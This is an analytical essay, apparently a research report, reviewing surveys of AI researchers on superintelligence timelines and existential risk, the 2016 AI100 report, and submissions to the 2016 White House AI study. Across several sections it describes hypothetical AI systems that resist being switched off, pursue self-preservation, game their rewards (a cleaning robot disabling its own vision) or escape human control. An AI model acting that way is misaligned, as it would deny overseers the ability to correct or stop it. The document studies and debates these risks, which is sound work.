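Etzioni's larger mistake was not asking about danger, as Allan Dafoe and Russell objected in their reply in the same magazine. He had counted anyone who expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away as seeing no threat. That group included Russell himself, and would have included Bostrom, who also expected a late date. Dafoe and Russell added that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

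This reply refutes the headline. Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016, but did not defend the inference that superintelligence is no threat because it is far off. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that time would tell on the rest. The headline also did not fit Etzioni's own opinion very well, since Inverse quoted him calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more.

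The poll is still decent evidence about timing. The fellows were senior, two in five of them replied, and none of those who replied expected superintelligence within a decade.

### Who answered the other surveys

Dafoe and Russell relied on an earlier survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses. The responses came from four very different groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI (43 responses), people at two conferences on general AI (72), members of the Greek AI association (26) and the 100 most-cited living AI authors (29). Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences, so 115 of the 170 responses came from people who had attended their events. The most-cited authors are the best guide to mainstream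 opinion, but only 29 of them responded.

The later surveys drew on a much more uniform population. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. They collected the answers in May and June 2016. Katja Grace's organization, AI Impacts, repeated the exercise with authors from the same two conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023 the group widened the survey to six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the journal article on the last two rounds.

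| Survey | People invited | Responses | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549, in four groups | 170 (31%) | 2040 (most-cited authors: 2050) | Mean 18% (most-cited authors: 8%) |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 193 AAAI fellows | 80 (41%) | No question | No question |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 1,634 conference authors | 352 (21%) | 2061 | Median 5%, mean 9% |
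| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 4,271 conference authors | 738 (17%) | About 2060 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | About 20,000 authors | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 9% |

### Answers about dates

Müller and Bostrom, like Muehlhauser's article, defined human-level AI as AI that can do most human professions. They asked people by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it, and the median answers from the most-cited authors were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Grace's group used a harder test, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so one would expect later dates. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 10 percent chance of this within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45.

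These figures show that the timelines of centuries Ng and Brooks had suggested to the public were a minority view among AI researchers in the 2010s. Their colleagues mostly expected the underlying capability within the lifetimes of people already born, so "decades away" was a fair summary of expert opinion.

Some researchers did share the skeptics' doubts, however. A quarter of the fellows Etzioni surveyed said never. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 percent said never. Müller and Bostrom published these votes alongside their own results. They left "never" answers out of their medians. This hardly affects the median year for a 50 percent chance, for which only 7 people said never, but 28 people said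 never for a 90 percent chance. If that median had included all 170 people, it would have been somewhat later than the published 2075, at about the 60th percentile of those who named a year.

The forecasts also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The combined forecast was 122 years for occupations and 45 for tasks, although the answers should have been close because occupations are made up of tasks. The gap remained in 2023, when the forecasts were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. The way the team asked for probabilities also made a difference. In 2023, respondents who had to name a year for each probability gave human-level AI even odds within 17 years, while those who had to give a probability for each year gave it even odds within 34 years.

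Individuals disagreed even more than the averages suggest. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that several 2016 respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100. A few dozen published researchers were sure it would come by 2050, although the blog's author had often heard that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of it before then.

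In the 2023 survey, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. An official who based a policy on the 2022 date would have had to revise the policy a year later, so anyone using such dates for planning should allow for big changes.

### Answers about harm

Computer scientists disagreed about the danger of intelligent machines before Bostrom and his critics did. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took of 67 British and American computer scientists in about 1972. Some of them answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

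Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 percent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13 percent to "on balance bad," which together make up the paper's headline figure of about one in three. That figure depends on who was sampled. People at the general-AI conferences gave catastrophe 24 percent, while the most-cited authors gave it 8 percent and gave the two good outcomes 60 percent.

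Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad result. This is correct, but "more than half" could be as few as 15 people, and an "on balance bad" result may not involve extinction. They made a better point when they noted that Bostrom had at least asked researchers about the risk.

Grace's group asked nearly the same question, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. The median answer was 5 percent in all three rounds, but answers varied widely. In 2022, 25 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and 48 percent put it at 10 percent or more.

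In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one. In 2022, 59 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A skeptic who complained about films and killer robots was therefore expressing a view that most of the field shared, but many of those who agreed would not have called the risk zero.

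Other surveys found less concern. Grace and colleagues' 2025 article describes a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey by another team, only 36 percent of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That result is hard to reconcile with a median of 5 percent for something even worse, though the nuclear-war question set a deadline and the groups were different. In a 2022 forecasting study, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events.

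### Important, but not yet urgent

Of the skeptics' claims, the surveys most supported the one that it was too early to work on the problem. In 2016 Grace and colleagues showed respondents a short version of Russell's argument about misstated goals and self-preservation. Seventy percent said this was at least a moderately important problem, and only 11 percent said it was not a real problem. But 63 percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

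This is close to what Ng said about himself in the Fusion interview, but far from Etzioni's headline. Almost half of the 2016 respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, and about one in eight wanted a lower one. The survey defined safety research as any work on reducing AI's risks, including near-term ones, so the result does not show that half the field wanted more work on extinction.

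By 2022, the share of respondents who thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable than other work had fallen from a majority to 40 percent. Another 33 percent thought it was equally valuable, and 27 percent thought it was more valuable. The share who wanted a higher priority for safety research rose from 49 percent to 69 percent.

### How far to trust the surveys

Critics attacked the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and most of their objections also apply to the earlier rounds. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that respondents had to assume for several questions that human-level AI would be built, and he doubted that they were doing careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey gave no mechanism for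 extinction. Others pointed to funding from organizations that campaign on AI risk.

Dietterich was right that the figure of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome is conditional on human-level AI, so someone who thinks such AI is impossible has to answer as if it were possible. But the 2022 survey also asked a random subset of respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, without that assumption. The median of the 149 answers was again 5 percent.

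The most worrying possibility is that people who fear AI were more willing to answer. Müller and Bostrom lost one skeptic when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused their "biased questionnaire" as a waste of time. They then pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers, far too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. Grace's *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, gives stronger evidence against such a bias in the 2023 round. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was also 5 percent.

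This makes a large distortion unlikely in 2023, but it is less reassuring for 2022, when only 73 percent of respondents finished. It also can't show what the 85 percent who never responded in 2023 believed. Still, 58 percent of about 2,700 people in 2023, or nearly 1,600 published researchers, saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, there would still be serious researchers who were concerned.

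Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior people were more likely to respond to the surveys. The 2016 data support this. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, who also had many more citations. Grace and colleagues called these differences small. They probably had little effect on the answers about harm, because senior and junior researchers gave similar answers in 2023.

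The inconsistent answers are a more serious weakness, as Grace concedes. In 2022, one randomly chosen group gave a median probability of 5 percent to extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. Another gave 10 percent to the same outcome through human failure to control AI, even though the first question already covered that route. Grace responds that the team asks each question in several ways and publishes the differences, and that rough guesses are still useful evidence against the claim that nobody in AI is worried. That seems right. The surveys are poor forecasts of when AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, but they are reasonable evidence of what researchers believed, which is what matters for claims about expert consensus.

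### Did researchers know the arguments?

Researchers can have an opinion on a risk without having studied the case for it. To test this, Severin Field surveyed 111 graduate students, academics, engineers and safety researchers, about 10 percent of those he emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He asked how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence," Bostrom's thesis that agents with different final goals would share some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well.

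Respondents who knew the terms were more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

Field's data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Some of that correlation may come from safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample, know the vocabulary and chose their jobs because of the risk. People who already worry about the risk also have more reason to read about it. Respondents' opinions barely changed after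 Field had them read a short passage, in some cases one by Russell. 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many knew the idea without knowing its name.

Still, the survey weakens appeals to researchers' authority on this subject, because some researchers who knew how to build AI systems did not know the argument that these systems might resist control. Field surveyed researchers after 2022, and researchers in 2016 had had less time to come across the argument.

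### The same mistake in 2026

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the largest recent survey, which 4,260 researchers answered in June and July 2024. It classed 3 percent of the answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" as existential risk. Responsible AI UK wrote about the survey under a headline much like Etzioni's, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answered, "Our survey suggests not."

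Asking researchers for their greatest worry doesn't reveal what else they worry about. The most common answer, malicious use, came from only 11 percent, but that doesn't mean the other 89 percent are unconcerned about it. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass misinformation might well write "misinformation." The result does show that extinction is seldom researchers' greatest worry, which is useful for a government deciding how to divide its attention.

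O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize Grace's surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and for using probabilities that hide how uncertain they are. The criticism is fair, given how much the forecast dates change with the wording of the questions. Their own sample has a weakness similar to the one critics found in Grace's. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analyzed amount to about 4 percent of the people they emailed.

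### What an official could have said

When the White House published its report in October 2016, officials had two recent surveys available. Grace and colleagues had collected their answers but did not publish them until May 2017. An official could have reported that most AI researchers expected human-level AI to take decades, and that among senior researchers very few expected superintelligence within 25 years and a quarter thought it would never come. Only one recent survey of any standing could have been cited on danger, and in it 29 highly cited researchers gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 8 percent. An accurate summary would have been that experts thought the technology was distant and had rarely been asked how dangerous it would be. The surveys did not support a claim that experts had judged the risk to be negligible, or that most of them were alarmed.

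By the end of 2022, there was much better evidence on harm, and it was wrong to say that "experts are not worried." An official could have reported that, in the largest survey, the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if human-level AI was built. A quarter saw no chance, nearly half saw at least a 10 percent chance, and about seven in ten wanted more safety research. The official should have added that most language-technology researchers in another survey did not find an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible this century. It was still accurate to say that human-level AI was "probably decades away," because machine-learning researchers gave it an even chance of arriving by around 2060, or a century later when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

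## What did the 2016 AI100 report say?

Besides surveys, officials in 2016 had a long assessment of AI by a panel of 17 experts, written partly for governments. It was released on September 1, six weeks before the White House published its own report. The panel worked for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that plans to review the field every five years for at least a century. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel, and Brooks and Etzioni were members.

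*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016) is 52 pages long, but only a few sentences are about whether AI could threaten humanity. In one, the panel claimed that AI is not an imminent threat, which even Russell accepted. In another, it made the very different claim that superhuman robots are probably not possible at all, but gave almost no support for it.

### The skeptics of 2009

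AI100 grew out of a study that began in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. He chaired the group with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The subjects listed in AAAI's announcement included machines that reach or surpass human intelligence. One subgroup examined public fears about losing control of AI, a second looked at nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and a third considered law and ethics. After several months of emails and calls, the members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

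In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" among panel members about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Members had reviewed earlier writing on the idea. They agreed that more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems will do would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely each version of it was.

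The group then suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not explain why. They came closest when they compared their meeting with molecular biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar. The biologists had recently learned to modify genetic material and met during a moratorium on some of their own research. AI had advanced much more gradually, and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to think that superintelligence is far off, but not that people could control it. The group's advice to assure the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely also seems premature if some members thought the idea still needed a proper definition.

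Several of these people later worked on AI100. The membership list from AAAI includes Etzioni and Sarit Kraus, who joined the 2016 panel, and Horvitz, Barbara Grosz and Alan Mackworth, who sat on the seven-member standing committee that oversaw the panel.

Horvitz proposed the hundred-year study to Stanford in early 2014. His founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), suggested 18 topics, including the loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether this was possible, how it might happen, and what research would help people understand "the rise of a dangerous superintelligence." He treated loss of control as an open question, though he expected the harm from slow adoption of useful AI to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised. He thought studies could calm people either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely,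 but the 2016 panel did neither.

### A question about cities

The standing committee had expected to spend several years preparing the first report. Within months of AI100's launch in December 2014, AI was entering daily life too quickly for that, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). The committee shortened the schedule. It considered surveying the whole field or studying a single technology or application, and chose life in a typical North American city by 2030 as the theme.

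The panel's task was to identify likely advances in AI over 15 years, their effects on city life, and the research, laws and policies that would be needed. The panel chose eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment and entertainment. Members brainstormed online, drafted the text in one day in February 2016, revised it, and met again in July to pick out the main messages.

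The 2016 AI100 report focused on North American cities and covered subjects such as robot vacuum cleaners, online courses and traffic lights, which reveal little about superintelligence. A project with a century ahead of it can leave other subjects to later panels. The committee took this approach with military uses, stating in the preface that they were out of scope and that it did not mean to minimize their importance. The focus left no room for a study of superintelligence either, but the panel gave a verdict on it anyway. The panel was also poorly placed to judge whether AI threatened humankind even in the short run, because weapons were outside its scope.

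Grosz and Stone conceded that the rushed schedule made the panel less diverse in geography and academic field than they had wanted. The non-AI members came from law, political science, policy and economics. Neither Bostrom nor Russell was on the panel or the standing committee. The acknowledgments thank Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees," but the text records no disagreement about long-term risk.

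According to Grosz and Stone, the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered "excessively optimistic or pessimistic" and wanted a balanced and sober assessment by people closely involved in the technology. This approach is sensible for newspaper stories about robot armies but not for Bostrom's argument, because the dispute was about whether his position was excessively pessimistic. A panel can only find that out by examining the argument. If it leaves out positions it has already judged excessive, its report will look balanced even if those positions are correct.

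### "Imminent" and "possible"

The panel wrote in the executive summary that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." Its reason was that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent," and nobody was likely to in the near future. This claim is only about timing, so someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everybody in 2070 can agree with it.

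The evidence of the time mostly supported the claim. Hardly any of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within 25 years. But "no cause for concern" was a little too strong. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2024, well inside the panel's 15-year period. Human-level AI would not necessarily be a catastrophe, but a 10 percent chance of it within eight years was some cause for concern if nobody knew how to control the AI that came after it.

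Two pages later, the overview begins by dismissing the frightening AI of films and novels as fiction. Unlike in the movies, the panel wrote, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible." "On the horizon" repeats the claim about timing, while "or probably even possible" covers all of the future. The two claims have very different consequences for policy, because a government has nothing to prepare for if superhuman machines are impossible but still has to ask how long preparation would take if they are merely distant.

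On a more charitable reading, a "race of superhuman robots" means only the robot armies of science fiction, which the panel had just mentioned. The sentence would then be reasonable, but it would not be about superintelligence, which does not need a robot body or have to form a race. An official reading the overview could easily have missed the distinction, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who had studied the subject for years, took the sentence as a claim about what machines can ever do.

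On that stronger reading, the claim was a minority opinion among AI researchers. In Etzioni's poll, taken about six months before the report came out, only a quarter of the fellows answered "never." The claim also doesn't fit what the panel's two best-known skeptics said elsewhere. Brooks accepted that general AI was possible in principle, and Etzioni accepted that AI could spell doom in the very long run. Seventeen people had to agree on the text, and quite possibly most of them paid little attention to half a sentence about films.

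### Looking for the argument

The rest of the report contains no argument that superhuman AI is impossible, but several passages are relevant to the risk, and some are reasonable.

The panel stressed that no "general purpose" AI existed and that every application had taken years of research and "a careful, unique construction." Grosz and Stone made the point more forcefully two years later, writing that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction." They explained that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms, so it is a mistake to assume that a machine that can do one could soon do the other. This is Brooks's argument about performance and competence. It described the systems of 2016 well, but it does not follow that nobody will ever build a general one.

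The panel also expected researchers to run into "the inevitable limitations" of relying entirely on deep learning and to return to some older methods. If the panel was right, human-level AI would need more than bigger networks, which is a reason to expect it later. But the panel did not explain what the limitations were or why they were inevitable.

The report's remarks about the speed of progress are more relevant to Bostrom. The panel wrote that AI improves in a "continual, incremental way" and does not arrive "as a bolt from the blue," and it expected future advances to come gradually enough for people to adapt. If that is right, the first superintelligence is less likely to gain a lead that nobody can overcome, which weakens Bostrom's fourth step. But the panel was generalizing from the field's past, and it added that small improvements in methods, computing power or data could occasionally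 lead to "novel, game-changing applications."

The report's own chapter on transportation shows how progress can surprise experts even if each technical step is small. In 2004, research teams failed to get a driverless car through a desert course. Progress over the next eight years was "speedy and surprising," in the panel's words, and cars were soon driving themselves on city streets, which few people had predicted in 2000. The standing committee had a similar experience when it planned to spend several years on its first report and found within months that it couldn't.

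The panel thought it unlikely that near-term AI systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people." Bostrom's machine harms people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, so it doesn't choose harm in this sense. The panel came closer to his problem when it discussed legal liability for AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect. Courts usually award damages only for injuries that someone could have foreseen, so an innocent victim might go uncompensated. But the panel considered only accidents small enough for a court to handle.

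The panel was much bolder about economics than about superintelligence. It called it "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a single generation, but it also looked far beyond 2030, to a time when most citizens' work might no longer pay for an acceptable standard of living. It suggested that our artificially intelligent "children" should then support us, as grown children support aging parents in traditional societies, and wrote that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth. This is hard to reconcile with its treatment of superintelligence. If people should already be debating who will benefit from machines that do most of the paid work, they could surely also debate whether anyone will be able to control those machines.

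The passage most relevant to whether superintelligence is possible counts against the claim. In its chapter on what AI is, the panel described intelligence as a spectrum with many dimensions. It wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality," and not in kind. It added that the brain has no special status on this view, and that some systems already exceed human intelligence, at least in speed. If so, engineers would get from a calculator to a human mind by increasing those four things, and there is no obvious reason they would have to stop at the human level. A defender of the overview could say that a practical barrier, such as cost or complexity, will stop them, but the panel did not name one.

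None of the report's 161 footnotes cites Good, Bostrom or Stuart Russell, so readers could not use the notes to follow up on superintelligence risk.

The panel's first recommendation was that all levels of government should acquire technical expertise in AI. Without it, officials "may simply take the word of industry technologists" and approve a sensitive application that nobody had properly vetted. This was good advice, and it also applied to the overview. An official with some technical knowledge could have asked why superhuman robots were probably impossible, and would have found that the panel had published no answer. The panel was more worried that public fear would lead to bad regulation.

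### Reactions in September 2016

Grosz and Stone later listed the report's most important messages, and neither statement about the threat is among them. The press still led with the threat. MIT Technology Review's article, published the same day as the report, opened with the news that AI was unlikely to enslave or eliminate humankind "within the next decade or so." Georgia Tech's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016) links to the article and gives its date, and gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe* reposts the full text. GeekWire told its readers to put away their nightmares of a robot uprising, "at least for the next 15 years." Both outlets kept the time limit, so their opening lines were more careful than the panel's overview.

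Etzioni called the report a "coming-of-age moment for the field" and told MIT Technology Review that "the fearmongering is not based on any data." He was right that nobody had data on superintelligent machines, since none existed, but nobody had data showing that they are probably impossible either. The closest thing to data on what experts believed was his own poll, which went against that claim. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech professor who studies autonomous weapons, also welcomed the report, as a change from "the so-called experts of doom."

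Bruce Brown of the technology site Digital Trends quoted Stone explaining the panel's thinking. Stone said some people worry that robots will suddenly be able to do many things we don't want, and will do them "spontaneously." Brown added that robots with wills of their own and a concern for their own survival were far beyond current capabilities. This answers the fear that machines will suddenly develop wills of their own and rebel, but not Bostrom's argument about self-preservation.

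Tegmark had signed the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking and Russell, and was president of the Future of Life Institute, which studies technologies that might threaten human existence. He agreed with the panel about the opportunities but thought it might have dismissed the risks of unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. The panel's claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible was "controversial," he said, and some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic.

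Russell wrote to the magazine that he agreed there was no cause for concern about an imminent threat. He disagreed "that there is no long-term risk," a conclusion he said the panel had implied by dismissing people with long-term concerns. The panel never states that conclusion outright. In the same week, Berkeley announced the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, with Russell as its leader.

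Russell's reply is hard to fault, because he accepts everything the panel had evidence for and rejects only the step from "not soon" to "not ever." But he published it in a magazine, while the panel's report carried the names of Stanford and 17 experts. Grosz and Stone believed the report helped shape a series of White House workshops and the resulting reports.

### What AI100 said later

Michael Littman of Brown University chaired a second panel of 17, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) in September 2021. Julie Shah of MIT was the only member of the 2016 panel to return. The report answered 14 questions about AI and society, including one about danger.

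AI100's *What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) took loss of control more seriously than the 2016 report had. The panel wrote that as AI systems become more capable and society relies on them more, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning." It also mentioned new research on systems that depend less on "explicit, and easily misspecified, objectives." Misspecified objectives are the central problem in Bostrom's book, and Russell had proposed research of this kind.

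The 2021 panel gave the subject only a couple of sentences there, with no probability or date, before turning to machines that can spy and kill at scale and to "techno-solutionism," the belief that AI can fix everything. The emphasis on present harms is understandable. A summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI quoted Littman as saying that in five years AI had gone from research labs to "something that's out in society affecting people's lives." Still, the 2021 panel treated loss of control as a danger that grows with the technology, whereas the 2016 panel had treated it as a story from the movies.

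In April 2024, four of AI100's leaders, including Horvitz and Stone, published *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which made ten recommendations for research, policy and practice. In its first sentence, they predicted that AI would bring immense opportunities and "significant risks and challenges." They thought it quite likely that AI would change human life within a few decades as much as industrialization had. That comparison does not imply superintelligence or extinction. The 2016 panel, which Stone chaired, had also thought that AI could transform society, but it had expected the change to be for the better if people kept an open mind. On AI100's five-year schedule, the third panel report was due in 2026.

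## How did skeptical advice reach the White House in 2016?

The White House began its own study of AI in May 2016, four months before AI100 published its report. Officials heard the skeptical view at public workshops and in written comments, and included some of it in the report they released on October 12. The only consensus they attributed to outside experts was that general AI was at least decades away. The officials themselves concluded that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and their main argument for this would hold even if the skeptics were wrong.

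### The workshops

On May 3, Ed Felten, a Princeton professor then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, announced a series of workshops and a working group of federal agencies. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he listed jobs, safety and regulation among the difficult questions about AI, and noted that AI systems can behave in surprising ways. FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported that the announcement followed public commentary about an "apocalyptic threat" from learning machines.

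OSTP planned four workshops but held five, between May 24 and July 7. More than 2,000 people attended in person, according to the resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Universities and professional societies co-hosted the events, and several had links to the skeptics. Etzioni spoke at the first workshop, in Seattle, as did the law professor Ryan Calo, another member of the AI100 panel. Felten also attended, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AAAI, which had polled its fellows for Etzioni in March, co-hosted the second workshop, in Washington, and Stanford co-hosted the third.

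The fourth workshop, at Carnegie Mellon University on June 28, was about safety and control. One speaker was Dario Amodei, lead author on a new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. The robot could earn the reward by cleaning the room or by switching off its own vision. This is the same fault as in Bostrom's example of the electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Officials quoted the paper's list of problems at length in their report. So they did hear a version of Bostrom's argument, although it was about household robots and came from a machine-learning researcher.

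### The written responses

On June 27, OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) invited comments from researchers, companies, charities and consumers by July 22. Felten and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, released all 161 responses on September 6 (Felten and Lyons, 2016). The collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is very uneven. One respondent asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and another welcomed "our new arificial overlords." One person sent three comments and another sent the same comment twice, so there were fewer than 161 respondents.

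AAAI's response would have stood out because the society described itself as the largest in AI, with over 3,000 members. Its government relations committee prepared the response in coordination with its president. AAAI told OSTP, "Most AI researchers are skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'," and attributed the idea to Bostrom's book and to prominent people "from non-AI disciplines." It said successes such as AlphaGo had misled people into thinking AI systems had general, human-level intelligence. It also asked that no one curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat."

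AAAI cited no survey, although it had recently sent Etzioni's poll to its own fellows. Based on that poll, the sentence is fair if "skeptical about the prospects" means that researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, but wrong if it means that they did not expect it ever. An official could also easily have read the sentence to mean that researchers thought superintelligence would be harmless, a question the poll did not include.

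Elsewhere in its answer on safety, AAAI called research on making AI safer "urgently needed," proposed a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering," and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. It conceded that nobody clearly knew how to build moral values into machines, which is close to where Bostrom's argument begins. But it claimed that losing control of an AI system is "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. That is true of a malfunctioning trading program, because it does nothing to stop its owners from switching it off. Bostrom had argued that a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to stop them, and AAAI did not rebut that argument.

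Bostrom's own response, for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was milder than AAAI's description might suggest. He told OSTP that regulating AI because of these concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable," since current systems were not nearly powerful enough to threaten society on such a scale and might not be for decades. He asked for federal money for technical safety research, and listed four topics that researchers could start on immediately:

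- how to keep a system behaving well when people can check its work only occasionally
- how to make sure a system has no incentive to resist interruption
- how to stop a system from gaming its reward
- how a system can work out what people want when they do not state it, or do not behave rationally

This was a practical answer to Ng's claim that he did not know how to work productively on the problem. Bostrom also named six AI researchers who shared his long-term concerns, including Stuart Russell, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Officials could therefore weigh these names against AAAI's remark about other disciplines.

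The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Muehlhauser had once led, collected some of the other responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. In MIRI's own submission, Nate Soares wrote that researchers were worried that machines would pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what people intended, and that they were not worried about machines becoming conscious and rebelling. Soares, too, advised against broad regulation. He wanted research on control, and in the long run he wanted governments to encourage developers to cooperate instead of racing each other.

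Anthony Aguirre responded for the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark led. He argued that people who write down a goal leave out things they take for granted, and cannot reliably identify what they left out. He also expected that as AI systems became more effective, "efficiency pressures" would lead people to depend on them and hand over control, even when nobody fully understood them. This directly challenged Etzioni, whose case for safety depended on people keeping intelligent machines under close control. Aguirre asked for more funding for research on several lists of problems, including the one in Amodei's paper.

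The AI companies said less about the long run. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public money could help researchers work on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems occurred. DeepMind asked for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and discussed privacy and unfair algorithms. Two of its founders were on Bostrom's list, but in its response the company did not mention loss of control to a superintelligent machine, and described AI as "a tool that we humans will design, control and direct."

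The most dismissive responses came from business groups and think tanks, not from researchers. The US Chamber of Commerce claimed that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient, which Soares explicitly denied. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belong in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs." It praised Felten for saying in his May announcement that current AI "is confined to narrow, specific tasks." A policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation told FedScoop that the center wanted the government to dispel theories about a robot apocalypse. These groups mainly wanted to prevent regulation, so their advice is poor evidence of what AI researchers believed.

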